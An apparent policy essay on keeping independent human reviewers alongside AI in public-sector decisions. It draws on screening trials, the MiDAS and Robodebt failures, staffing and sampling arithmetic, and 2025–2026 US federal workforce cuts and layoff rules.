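The UK responded with a larger trial. Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the November 2026 launch of EDITH, which is planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 screening sites, with £10 million of public money. At least one radiologist will read every scan. The National Health Service (NHS) will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current method. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), women can ask for a reading without AI, so the NHS has to keep some readers who can work without it throughout the trial.

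Ireland is at an earlier stage. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that its health service is "exploring" the technology because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, the staff who take the scans. AI that reads scans wouldn't directly relieve that shortage. In Norway, Wethe Koch told Tidsskriftet (2025), a medical journal, that the MASAI trial was solid but might not apply there, because Norway and Sweden differ in which women they screen, how often, and how many they call back. A Norwegian trial was already under way.

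This caution is reasonable even after a successful trial of more than 100,000 women, because MASAI used one AI product and one make of scanner, and mostly experienced radiologists at a single hospital unit did the reading. A benefits agency that wanted to drop its reviewers because another state's trial went well would also be relying on results from a different setting, probably with larger differences in law and in claimants.

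### Removing the reviewer in stages

Few agencies can run a trial as large as MASAI. Utah began a much smaller pilot on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

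The first change matters most because after 100 cases the physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, only discover it later. That is tolerable here because the AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill within a day.

The number of patients treated is a weak reason to relax supervision, because even 100 prescriptions without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. The physician also starts from the AI's choice and may approve a poor one. Relaxing supervision in stages limits the damage while an agency learns, and the weekly sample keeps someone checking. But doctors do not treat a randomly chosen group of patients without the AI, so the state lacks the comparison it would need to know whether the AI does as well as the doctors did.

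### Michigan and Australia skipped the test

In both of the best-known failures, a computer applied fixed rules, not machine learning, to welfare records after a government had removed the person who used to check them.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. Until then, when a claimant's account of earnings didn't match an employer's, staff investigated and decided whether the claimant had committed fraud. MiDAS could make that finding without them. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state expected to run the agency with fewer people and, according to press accounts, cut about a third of the staff around the time of the launch. Claimants found to have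 committed fraud had to repay the money with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and reported in 2017 that 85 percent were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44 percent of those were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed. But 44 percent is a very high error rate for a process that involved staff, and it fits the earlier distinction between approving a computer's answer and working out one's own.

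Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, nearly two years after the launch and after claimants had sued, and took about two more years to establish how many were wrong. It refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay claimants another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. A very small test would have revealed the problem. If one caseworker had investigated 20 randomly chosen findings by the computer, about 17 would have turned out to be wrong.

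Australia's scheme, later known as Robodebt, was larger. Officers in the Department of Human Services used to investigate when a person's tax record showed more income than the person had declared while on benefits. They could ask employers for payslips, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016, the department automated most of this work and left people to disprove the debts. By the end of that year, it was starting about 20,000 cases a week. In its 2015 budget, the government had counted on saving well over A$1 billion.

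The computer often had only a yearly income figure from the tax office, so it spread that figure evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported no income, so the system calculates that she was overpaid. A caseworker with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

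Robodebt has no single error rate because averaging alone was not a lawful basis for any of the debts. The Federal Court of Australia, approving a settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had repaid a total of A$751 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

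People noticed the fault much sooner than that. Newspapers reported complaints within months of the launch, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. The tribunal had identified the fault, but the department had no rule that obliged it to respond.

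### A procedure for removing a reviewer

An agency that wants to drop a second reviewer should first run the old and new arrangements over the same months, with a computer randomly assigning cases to each. It should test the whole arrangement it plans to use, including the remaining staff, because an AI's accuracy alone doesn't show how people will behave once they see its answers. The old arrangement must keep all its reviewers until the test ends. If managers cut the team partway through, the remaining reviewers will be overworked, and almost any system could outperform them.

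Before the first case, the agency should write down its margin, meaning how many more missed errors it would accept, and why. "No significant difference" is too weak a standard, because a small trial will usually find none even if the new arrangement is much worse. MASAI required the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below the margin, so a trial with too few women would probably have failed. A benefits agency needs separate margins for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, because an improvement in one could hide harm in the other. It also needs a limit at which it will halt the trial, and should first check against that limit well before most of the cases have gone through.

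Every trial should compare results with the original arrangement. Suppose an agency removes one reviewer after a trial that allows missed errors to rise by up to 20 percent, and a year later removes another after a trial that allows a 20 percent rise from the new level. Missed errors could rise by 44 percent in total without either trial failing.

Some harm takes a long time to appear. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out more than three years later. In casework, the equivalents are refusals overturned by a tribunal, debts the agency later cancels, and frauds discovered at the next year's tax filing. The agency has to follow both groups for the same length of time. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, so it also has to look for unreported harm, for example by reinvestigating a random selection of refusals. The wait for results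 is the hardest part of the procedure to defend in an efficiency drive, which usually needs savings within the current budget year. An agency under that pressure could begin with the kinds of case where errors surface within weeks.

If the new arrangement passes, the agency should still send a small random share of cases through the old one. MASAI's control group had its breast scans reviewed without AI, and a program that adopts the AI could keep reviewing a small share of scans that way. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely too heavily on AI once studies have shown it to be safe, and say that any program using it needs to monitor the algorithm's performance.

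Finally, the agency should state what would bring the reviewers back, who makes that decision and how fast it takes effect. One trigger is a rise in missed errors beyond the margin. Another should be a run of overturned decisions on the same point of law, the signal Australia ignored. Changes to the law or the software should at least bring back a larger sample until new results are in. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions of Transpara on old scans from Norway's screening program. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 percent. The update was mostly an improvement, but it would still change which women get a second radiologist under the MASAI rule.

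The MASAI team is keeping its scans to run later versions of the software on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. An agency could do the same with a store of settled cases. This costs far less than a new trial and can screen out a bad update, but it doesn't test the people who work with the software.

### Where a trial gives false comfort

A trial can miss a rare fault. If the AI disastrously misread one scan in 100,000, MASAI's AI group would more likely than not have contained no such scan. A trial can also include too few cases of even a fairly common cancer subtype to judge detection. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, against 40 in the control group. This was the only major type for which detection didn't rise, and Hernström and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was due to chance. Where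 a rare error would be catastrophic, an agency shouldn't treat a successful trial as sufficient grounds for removing the reviewer.

Fraud is a different problem from missed tumours, because organized fraudsters learn which claims go through without human review. They may hold back until the trial has ended and the reviewers have gone. The residual sample helps if fraudsters can't predict which claims it will include. An agency can also pay people to attack the new arrangement during the trial, although they will find only the weaknesses they think of.

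A comparison also can't detect errors that both groups share. If Australia had tested Robodebt against officers who averaged incomes the same way, the two groups would have agreed almost perfectly and both would have been wrong. The human group therefore has to gather its own evidence and apply the law itself. Someone outside the project should also check that the rule both groups follow is lawful.

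An accuracy trial also does not show whether the agency can do without the reviewer's other work. In MASAI, the software failed to process 342 scans in the AI group, so two radiologists read them, as is standard. This was easy to arrange because the same radiologists were already double-reading the control group's scans.

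## Working out how many reviewers to keep and what they cost

Suppose an agency decides 120,000 cases a year. A reviewer who works without AI takes 2 hours per case, and one who starts from the AI's proposal takes half an hour. Each reviewer costs the agency $100,000 a year and has 1,500 hours for casework after leave, training and meetings.

If the agency uses AI on every case, it needs 40 reviewers. An AI-free track that decides a random 5 percent of cases, or 6,000, needs 8 reviewers. The AI-assisted team then shrinks to 38, for a total of 46. Handling every case without AI would take 160 reviewers.

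The half hour per AI-assisted case may be too low. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, argue that this time should include later work on errors the reviewer missed. If 5 percent of cases came back and took 4 hours each to put right, the average would rise to 42 minutes and the agency would need 56 reviewers to run everything with AI. The 16 extra posts are twice the size of the track, and a business case that counted only the first half hour would omit them.

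### The measuring sample

A standard formula gives the number of randomly chosen cases the agency needs to estimate how often the AI is wrong:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the error rate the agency expects, d is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. For an expected error rate of 3 percent and a margin of 1 percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0291 / 0.0001, or about 1,118 cases. Reviewing these cases at 2 hours each takes 1.5 reviewers a year.

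Because the formula squares the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. A margin of half a point takes 4,472 cases and 6 reviewers. A margin of 3 points takes only 125 cases, but it couldn't distinguish a nearly perfect AI from one that is wrong 6 percent of the time. CMS, the agency that oversees Medicaid (the US health insurance program for people with low incomes), designed its reviews of each state's payment errors to be accurate within 3 percent.

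An agency's size matters much less. An agency with 12,000 cases a year would still need 1,023 reviews for the 1-point margin, so measurement would take up 8.5 percent of its caseload, compared with 0.9 percent at the larger agency. An agency that doesn't know its error rate can set p at 50 percent, the most cautious assumption, as *MAPS* (2025) did when people checked 2,000 items in a test of AI agents. But this raises the invented agency's sample to 9,604 cases, so it would do better to start with a pilot of a few hundred.

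Reviewers make mistakes too. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one human answer per case generally isn't enough to establish the AI's accuracy, and the cost of settling disagreements belongs in the budget. Suppose the reviewers are wrong in 10 percent of yes-or-no cases, independently of the AI. They will disagree with it in about 139 of the 1,118 cases. If a senior official spends 2 hours on each, the staffing needed rises from 1.5 to 1.7 reviewers. The estimate of the AI's error rate will still be slightly too low, at about 2.7 percent, because the AI and the reviewer will sometimes make the same mistake and nobody will recheck those cases.

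If the sample contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of cases sampled. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) calls this shortcut the "rule of three". After 1,118 reviews without an error, the AI could still be making 320 wrong decisions a year.

The 5 percent track provides 500 cases a month, compared with 93 from the minimum sample, so a sudden change shows up sooner. It is also large enough to estimate the error rate to within 1 point for each of five equally common kinds of case, which matters if the AI does well overall but badly on, say, self-employed claimants.

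US states already review samples of about this size to measure errors in unemployment benefits. The Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets a yearly sample of 360 to 480 paid claims for each state, plus 150 denied claims for each of three types of denial. Trained investigators reconstruct each claim and check the facts with claimants, employers and others. At a 3 percent error rate, 480 claims would give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The program covers the whole claims process and isn't specific to AI, but it has produced data since 1988, which shows that a standing sample can last.

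Measuring the error rate takes far fewer reviewers than catching the errors. If the AI is wrong in 3 percent of cases and the agency wants only 1 percent of decisions to be wrong, reviewers have to find two-thirds of the errors. If cases are chosen at random, they would have to re-decide 80,000 a year, which takes 107 people. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes how to reduce that number by using the AI's confidence score to choose which cases to audit. If the tenth of cases with the lowest confidence contained two-thirds of the errors, 16 reviewers would be enough. The saving depends on how well the score identifies errors, and the agency needs a random sample to find that out.

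### Losing the AI for three months

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon had six months, PBS reported. The Office of Personnel Management, which had been using Claude for work that included "decision support", stopped shortly afterwards, according to FedScoop. The office was still in the early steps of adopting the tool, so it probably had little to replace. A court paused the order on March 26, and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, then restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026).

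If the invented agency loses its AI for three months, its 46 reviewers have 17,250 working hours (375 each) to decide the 30,000 cases that arrive. At 2 hours a case, they finish about 8,600, leaving a backlog of about 21,400. That assumes the 38 reviewers who normally work with AI can decide cases without it at full speed. If those 38 need 3 hours a case, the agency finishes only 6,250.

The delay is the backlog divided by the monthly output, a relationship known as Little's law. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies it to human review of AI output and notes that the backlog grows without limit while work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it. If the AI stayed off, an applicant who joined the queue at the end of the third month would wait more than seven months.

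The backlog remains after the AI comes back, because normal staffing only just covers new cases. If the agency closes the AI-free track and puts all 46 people on AI-assisted work, it can clear an extra 4,500 cases a quarter and catch up in about 14 months. But nobody would be checking the AI during those months, even though it had recently failed.

Ranking cases by urgency changes who waits. Suppose 20 percent of the cases are urgent because the applicant could lose a home or go without medicine. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, they finish only about 1,700 of the 6,000 urgent ones. If they take urgent cases first, they finish all 6,000 and about 2,600 others. The backlog is the same size but contains no urgent cases, and 32 reviewers would have been enough to finish all the urgent ones.

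This result is fragile. If the AI normally sorted the cases, people now have to, and at 5 minutes a case, sorting 30,000 cases takes 2,500 hours. If urgent cases also take 3 hours each, the agency finishes about 4,900 of them and leaves 1,100 people in serious trouble. Some ordinary cases will also become urgent as they wait. An agency can improve these numbers with little effort by agreeing beforehand on what counts as "urgent" and recording on each file, as it arrives, whether the case is urgent.

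### Why some idle time is useful

In the simplest case, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula for the average wait before work on a case begins:

wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average time per case

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time in use, and v measures how much the time per case varies, with 0 meaning that every case takes equally long. With 2-hour cases and v at 1, the average wait is 8 working hours when the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, 18 hours at 90 percent, 38 at 95 percent and 98 at 98 percent. Going from 80 to 95 percent gets 19 percent more work out of the reviewer but makes people wait almost five times as long. The reviewer can't save unused time from a quiet day for a busy one, and a fuller schedule leaves fewer gaps in which to catch up.

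Larger teams need proportionally less spare time because members who are free can take on work from those who are busy. A common rule, which *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces to a 1981 paper by Halfin and Whitt, sets the number of extra staff in proportion to the square root of the workload. In its simplest form, a unit with enough work for 8 people adds about 3 more, or 35 percent, while one with enough work for 160 adds about 13, or 8 percent. A budget office that sets one utilization target for every team will therefore cut small review units too deeply.

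Hospitals have a similar problem with the belief that 85 percent is the right bed occupancy, which *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* rejects as a general rule. In one simulation of 200 medical beds, patients began to have trouble getting a bed at 80 to 85 percent occupancy and crises emerged at around 90 percent, but those thresholds are specific to a pool of that size.

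Reviewers working on the measuring sample don't need this spare time. Their reviews can wait a week without hurting anyone, particularly if they are re-checks of finished cases, so a manager can fill their schedules.

Overload can also make review worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent checking one AI draft delays every other case in the queue, so busy reviewers sensibly let more drafts through unchecked. In one example, as risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, reviewers go from checking every draft with more than an 11 percent chance of error to checking only those with at least a 33 percent chance. Nobody has measured this in a benefits office, but the prediction gives an agency a reason to watch the workload of its AI-assisted staff as well as the track.

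### How the arithmetic fares in real offices

Missouri's call centers for SNAP, the US food benefit, are a good test because applicants had to complete an interview and many couldn't get through. In one month of 2023, the state refused half of all applicants for missing the interview. A federal judge ruled that the state had violated their right to due process.

Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, used the court records to test the formula that federal guidance mentions for staffing such centers. The formula assumes that callers who hang up never call back. People who need food do call back, so today's unanswered calls add to tomorrow's workload. At one center with 52 staff, the formula gave 125 as the number needed to bring the average wait below a minute, while a model that included repeat calls gave 194. The worst shortfall at any center was about 85 percent. The invented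 agency would have the same trouble in an outage. If answering people who ask about delayed cases takes a tenth of the reviewers' time, they finish about 7,800 cases instead of 8,600.

Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff, but Daw and colleagues also found that, in their model, 50 more would be enough if the average call took half as long.

In *Immigration Judge Hiring and Projected Impact on the Immigration Courts Backlog*, Straut-Eppsteiner (2023) estimated how many more judges US immigration courts would need to reduce their backlog. Each judge completed 509.6 cases in an average year, so the 649 judges would complete about 331,000. With 447,000 new cases arriving each year, the backlog would grow by 116,000 a year. Starting to shrink it would take about 300 more judges, or 800 if arrivals rose to 700,000.

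By the end of 2025, the number of permanent immigration judges had fallen to 557, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026). Even with the 52 temporary judges appointed by February 2026, the 2023 method gives a prediction of about 310,000 completed cases a year. TRAC (2026), which compiles immigration court records, counted 1,005,703 completed cases in the fiscal year to September 2026. The backlog fell sharply because the courts received only 560,433 new cases.

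The projection failed because cases per judge is partly a policy choice. EOIR (2025), the office that runs the courts, credited record output the year before to its own policy changes, including the withdrawal of more than 20 earlier policies. The totals don't measure whether the faster decisions were right. The invented agency could clear its outage backlog the same way, since 46 reviewers would finish all 30,000 cases if they spent 34 minutes on each. A staffing plan therefore has to specify what a proper review includes, or managers can meet any target by having reviewers do less on each case.

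### When the track pays for itself

The track breaks even when its yearly cost equals the yearly chance of a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed, multiplied by the harm avoided by finding it sooner. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate from 3 to 6 percent, adding about 300 wrong decisions a month that each do $2,000 of harm. Without the track, the agency learns of the fault after 14 months.

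Reviewers on the 5 percent track would normally find about 15 AI errors a month but would now find 30, so they might notice the increase within 2 months. Reviewers checking the smaller sample would find about 6 a month instead of 3 and might need 5 months to notice. The table compares each option with running all cases through AI-assisted review. The smaller sample re-checks finished cases, while the track replaces 2 AI-assisted reviewers and so adds only 6 posts.

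| Option | Extra posts | Extra yearly cost | Harm avoided per fault | Break-even chance of a fault each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 1,118 cases | 1.5 | $150,000 | $5.4 million | 1 in 36 |
| 5 percent track | 6 | $600,000 | $7.2 million | 1 in 12 |
| Expanding the sample into the track | 4.5 | $450,000 | $1.8 million | 1 in 4 |

The small sample is worth having even if such a fault is rare. Once the sample exists, the case for the larger track is much weaker, so measurement alone would seldom justify the extra posts.

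HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, calls this kind of break-even point a "switching value". Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes an invented project with a planned investment of £2 million, which remains worthwhile until the investment reaches £2.58 million. Few people could estimate a review track's inputs that closely. If the extra errors, the harm per error and the months saved are each half the original guess, the track's break-even chance rises from 1 in 12 to 2 in 3. The sample's rises to about 2 in 9, which is still plausible for an AI whose supplier updates it often. HM Treasury also tells officials to weigh effects they can't price, and a false accusation of fraud is one of them.

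Full fallback fails this test for most agencies. Going from 46 reviewers to 160 costs $11.4 million a year and prevents about 21,400 delays in a three-month outage. If such an outage has a 1 in 10 chance each year, the agency pays about $5,300 for each delay it prevents. When cases are ranked by urgency, those delays fall on the less urgent ones. The agency also gives up the entire staff saving from the AI, because it needed 160 reviewers before. An emergency service might accept that price. A licensing office would do better to arrange a second supplier, rotate its AI-assisted staff through the track so they stay in practice, and keep enough reviewers for the urgent cases. If 40 percent of cases were urgent, for example, it would need 64 reviewers, 18 more than it has.

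The measuring sample and the fallback staff should therefore be separate lines in the budget. The agency can defend 1.5 posts as the cost of knowing its error rate. But if it requests them together with the 114 people kept on in case of an outage, a budget office that rejects the outage argument may cut the sample too.

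## How efficiency drives choose what to cut

Officials in an efficiency drive usually follow a general instruction instead of working out what each unit is worth. US agencies received an unusually explicit one in 2025. On February 11, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agency heads to prepare for large-scale reductions in force (RIFs), the federal procedure for abolishing posts and laying off the people who hold them. On February 26, OMB and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the government's personnel rules, sent agencies guidance on what to cut.

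The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Review of U.S. Department of Education Changes in Staffing and Operations* (2026) quotes guidance in which OMB and OPM asked for "the maximum elimination of functions that are not statutorily mandated". They also told agencies to merge duplicative parts of the organization chart, cut "non-critical" posts, automate routine tasks, close or merge regional offices where service allowed, and use as few outside consultants and contractors as possible.

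### How an AI-free track fares under that instruction

The statutory test gives little protection to an AI-free review track, since few laws mention one. If a law gives claimants a hearing, the agency needs somebody to hold it, so reviewers of disputed cases are safer from cuts than those who measure the AI's errors or serve as backup in case it fails. But the law seldom requires the person holding the hearing to work without AI, so the agency could keep the hearing and stop making it independent of AI. OMB's requirement for human review of high-impact AI adds little protection because it comes from a memorandum, not a statute.

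The track is also duplicative by design. Whether it is "critical" depends on how the word is defined, but a hurried official will probably ask what would stop without it. Cutting the measuring team would not immediately stop any payments.

Defenders of redundant review have their best argument on the automation test. Deciding a routine claim is the kind of work OMB and OPM wanted machines to do, but they wanted this to free staff for "higher-value activities", and checking whether the machine is right could be one of them. A commentary in Government Executive (2026) similarly concludes that technology should take over routine work so that employees can concentrate on decisions that need human judgment. It notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs had credited AI and automation with part of its gains in claims processing. However, it also recommends judging agencies by measures such as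 how fast they process benefits and approve permits. A reviewer who finds wrongful refusals improves neither measure, and could improve both by moving to ordinary casework.

A legal mandate didn't guarantee that an office would be kept, either. The Education Department's inspector general found that some of the suboffices the department eliminated appeared to have statutory or oversight functions, although the department objected to any suggestion that it had stopped carrying out its duties.

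### Most departures were not layoffs

Some agencies abolished units, as the instruction would suggest, but most staff losses came from resignations and retirements. According to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), about 378,000 people left 22 large agencies during 2025 and 127,000 joined, for a net fall of 11.3 percent. About 83 percent of those who left had resigned or retired, including 129,000 who took deferred resignation, an offer of paid leave until a later departure date. Layoffs through a reduction in force (RIF) made up 1.7 percent of departures.

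OPM's *Reduction in Force* (2026), a proposal for new layoff rules, puts departures at about 317,000 and reports that more than 92.5 percent were voluntary. GAO's total includes temporary staff, which may partly explain why it differs from OPM's. On either count, very few people lost their jobs through a reduction in force.

Some employees resigned voluntarily but under threat of layoff. On Friday, February 28, 2025, the Department of Education offered staff up to $25,000 to leave, gave them until Monday to accept, and told them that a very significant reduction in force was coming. The threat of layoffs therefore removed more people than the 1.7 percent suggests. Layoffs also made up an unusually large share of the department's departures. The inspector general counted 1,227 layoffs among at least 1,579 departures in its first round of cuts.

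All 22 agencies shrank, but how much each one shrank depended a lot on hiring. The table's first two columns show shares of the average workforce during the year, and the last compares January 2026 with December 2024.

| Agency | Left | Hired | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 12.1% | 11.2% | −0.9% |
| Veterans Affairs | 12.1% | 6.2% | −7.3% |
| Social Security Administration | 15.1% | 0.2% | −13.7% |
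| Education | 70.4% | 7.2% | −45.6% |

Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs lost the same share of their staff, but Homeland Security replaced nearly everyone it lost. The Social Security Administration hired 91 people in a year when 8,146 left.

Protecting a post from layoff, even by law, therefore does not keep it filled. Across the 22 agencies, 17.6 percent of the workforce left. At that rate and with no hiring, the 8 reviewers on the invented agency's 5 percent track would fall to between 6 and 7 after a year and to between 4 and 5 after three. The small measuring sample, which needs 1.5 posts, costs little but is fragile. If two people share the work, there is about a 1 in 3 chance that at least one leaves within a year.

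### The instruments of reduction

A hiring freeze is the simplest way to cut staff, because an agency only has to leave vacancies open. President Trump imposed one in January 2025, and as of June 2026 it had no end date. It exempts immigration enforcement, national security, public safety, and cases where limiting hiring would conflict with the law. A review track could use only the last exemption. An agency can argue that it must hire reviewers if a statute requires it to review a set number of cases, but not if it reviews them by choice.

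Deferred resignation works faster. On January 28, 2025, OPM offered federal employees full pay and benefits until September 30 if they agreed to resign. Employees, rather than their managers, decided which jobs would go. Such offers appeal most to people close to retirement, who in a review track are often the ones who decided cases before the AI was introduced. Engstrom and Ho wanted the reviewers to include people with that experience.

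Agencies did refill some of the posts. Newhouse (2026), in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*, reports on one analysis. OPM disputed it, saying that by the same analysis agencies had not replaced around 85 percent of those who left. The figures are compatible, since 20,600 is about 16 percent of the 129,000 who left. A manager who can fill one post in six will probably choose those that draw complaints when left empty.

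Deferred resignation also continued after the first round of cuts. Heckman (2026) reports in *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts* that OPM had already shrunk by a third when it gave its healthcare and insurance staff another chance to take the offer. Federal News Network's *OPM cements rule allowing paid leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons* (2026) describes how OPM wrote this use of paid leave into its regulations in October 2026. A future administration could therefore repeat the offer easily.

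Dismissal during probation affects people who are new to a job, usually those in their first one or two years. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) explains that agencies used to base these decisions on performance and conduct. They can now also consider whether keeping the person would advance the organization's goals, and they must certify near the end of the period that the person should stay. At 11 agencies with health or safety missions, 19 percent of probationary employees left in 2025, compared with 15 percent of all employees. Most of those who left resigned. A review track that an agency has just set up, or rebuilt after a wave of retirements, would consist largely of probationary staff.

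Suppose three of the invented agency's eight reviewers are near retirement, three are in mid-career and two are in their first year. Two of those near retirement accept deferred resignation, the agency doesn't certify one of the first-year reviewers, and the freeze prevents it from replacing any of them. The agency hasn't abolished any posts, but its five remaining reviewers can decide only 3,750 cases a year, down from 6,000.

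### What changed in the layoff rules in 2026

A reduction in force (RIF) is the most formal way to cut staff, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found its own rules for it "cumbersome". New rules took effect on September 2, 2026. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from OPM's director to agencies, explains them.

An agency first defines a competitive area, the part of the organization within which people compete to stay. It then groups interchangeable jobs in that area and ranks the people who hold them, and the lowest-ranked lose their posts first. A person in the competitive service, the ordinary civil service, may then have a right to take a post from someone ranked lower, if the post is in the same area and the person qualifies for it.

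The old rules put tenure and length of service ahead of performance. The new ones put a person's last three performance ratings first, add points for veterans, and use length of service only to break ties. That could hurt reviewers if their agency rates people by how many cases they close. Three ratings of "fully successful" earn 9 points, and three ratings one level higher earn 15. If an AI-free reviewer and an AI-assisted caseworker hold interchangeable jobs, a reviewer with 25 years' service and 9 points would lose her job before a caseworker with 4 years' service and 15 points. The agency can avoid this by rating reviewers on accuracy, but it has to start years before a reduction in force, because the ratings come from the previous four years.

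Probationary employees no longer take part in the ranking, so an agency can keep or dismiss them without comparing them with anyone.

Employees who thought an agency had broken the RIF rules used to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency. Most now appeal to OPM, which also writes those rules, although many union-represented employees must use a negotiated grievance procedure instead. Employees can no longer take OPM's final decision to the federal appeals court, according to NADO's *OPM Finalizes Rules Broadening Reduction in Force Authority*. OPM could change the appeals process by regulation because Congress never wrote a right to appeal RIFs into the statute, according to the Federal Register's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026).

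Some recent changes have instead made layoffs harder. Congress temporarily banned them in late 2025, and the administration later withdrew its policy of mass layoffs during government shutdowns in a settlement with unions (Heckman, 2026, *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*).

### A separate unit or scattered reviewers

Under these rules, putting reviewers in a separate office can make them easier to cut. If the agency gives its 8 reviewers their own office and supervisor, that office can be a competitive area by itself. If the agency then abolishes every post in the area within 180 days, it doesn't have to rank anyone, and the reviewers have no right to posts elsewhere in the agency. They generally get 60 days' notice.

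An agency needs OPM's approval to create or substantially change a competitive area in the 90 days before it sends out notices, and it may not draw the boundaries to target particular employees. But the separate staff, supervisor and function that make a review office independent would also easily qualify it as a competitive area, which makes the office easy to close.

The agency could place the office inside a larger competitive area. OPM's *Competitive Areas in Reduction in Force (RIF)* (2025), a fact sheet on the earlier rules, explains that when an agency closes one office while neighbouring offices in the same area stay open, the closed office's staff may have rights to posts in the others. The new assignment right is also limited to the competitive area, so a wider area would still help. However, this would protect the reviewer's job without preserving the review, because a reviewer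 who moves to a claims team and starts working from the AI's proposals is no longer part of the AI-free track.

If the agency instead spreads the reviewers across its claims teams, where each spends part of the week deciding cases without AI, there is no review office to abolish. But if a claims team loses 15 percent of its staff and can't hire, everyone left has nearly 18 percent more work, and the manager will look for spare hours. She can tell the reviewers to stop their AI-free cases until the backlog clears. Under Kupor's memo, changes in work assignments and shifts in a unit's priorities ordinarily don't affect a competitive area. Moving work between offices of the same agency no longer triggers the procedures for transferring a function. As long as nobody loses a post or a grade, or displaces a colleague, the agency doesn't owe the reviewers a RIF notice or an appeal.

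Scattered reviewers are also less independent, because they share supervisors and case files with people who use the AI all day.

Closing a separate office at least leaves evidence. The agency has to issue notices and keep its reduction-in-force records for two years, and the office disappears from the organization chart. A review track scattered across the agency could stop in March without anyone outside knowing by December. A separate office is therefore the better choice for measuring the AI's errors, since those reviewers need independence anyway. Fallback capacity is different, because it depends on many people still being able to decide a case unaided.

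An agency can combine the two by having a small office draw the random sample, hide the AI's answers and keep the results, while caseworkers from across the agency take turns deciding the cases. Closing the office would end the measurement, but the agency would still have people who know how to work without the AI.

### Equal cuts, targeted cuts and attrition

The political scientist Charles Levine established the framework for research on this subject in two articles, *Organizational Decline and Cutback Management* (1978) and *More on Cutback Management* (1979). One choice he described was whether to cut all units equally or target specific ones. Equal percentage cuts look fair and spare leaders from ranking their units, but they hit a lean office as hard as a bloated one. Targeted cuts can protect what matters most, but they require more analysis and cause more conflict.

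President Clinton's 1993 order set the same minimum cut for every agency with more than 100 employees. Each had to eliminate at least 4 percent of its civilian positions over three years, through attrition or early retirement. OPM puts the eventual reduction under Clinton at about 400,000 employees. The Niskanen Center's *From Gore to DOGE* treats that effort as the last major precedent for the 2025 cuts, and its subtitle calls the whole history one of "failed workforce reform".

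A measuring sample loses little precision under equal cuts. If the invented agency cuts its sample of 1,118 cases by 10 percent, the margin of error grows from 1 percentage point to about 1.05. Halving the sample widens the margin only to about 1.4 points. Fallback capacity, however, shrinks in proportion to the cut. Targeted cuts are much more dangerous for the sample, because an official who has listed it as duplicative will abolish it, leaving the agency with no estimate. A manager who has to choose between a smaller sample and fighting for an exemption should usually accept the smaller sample.

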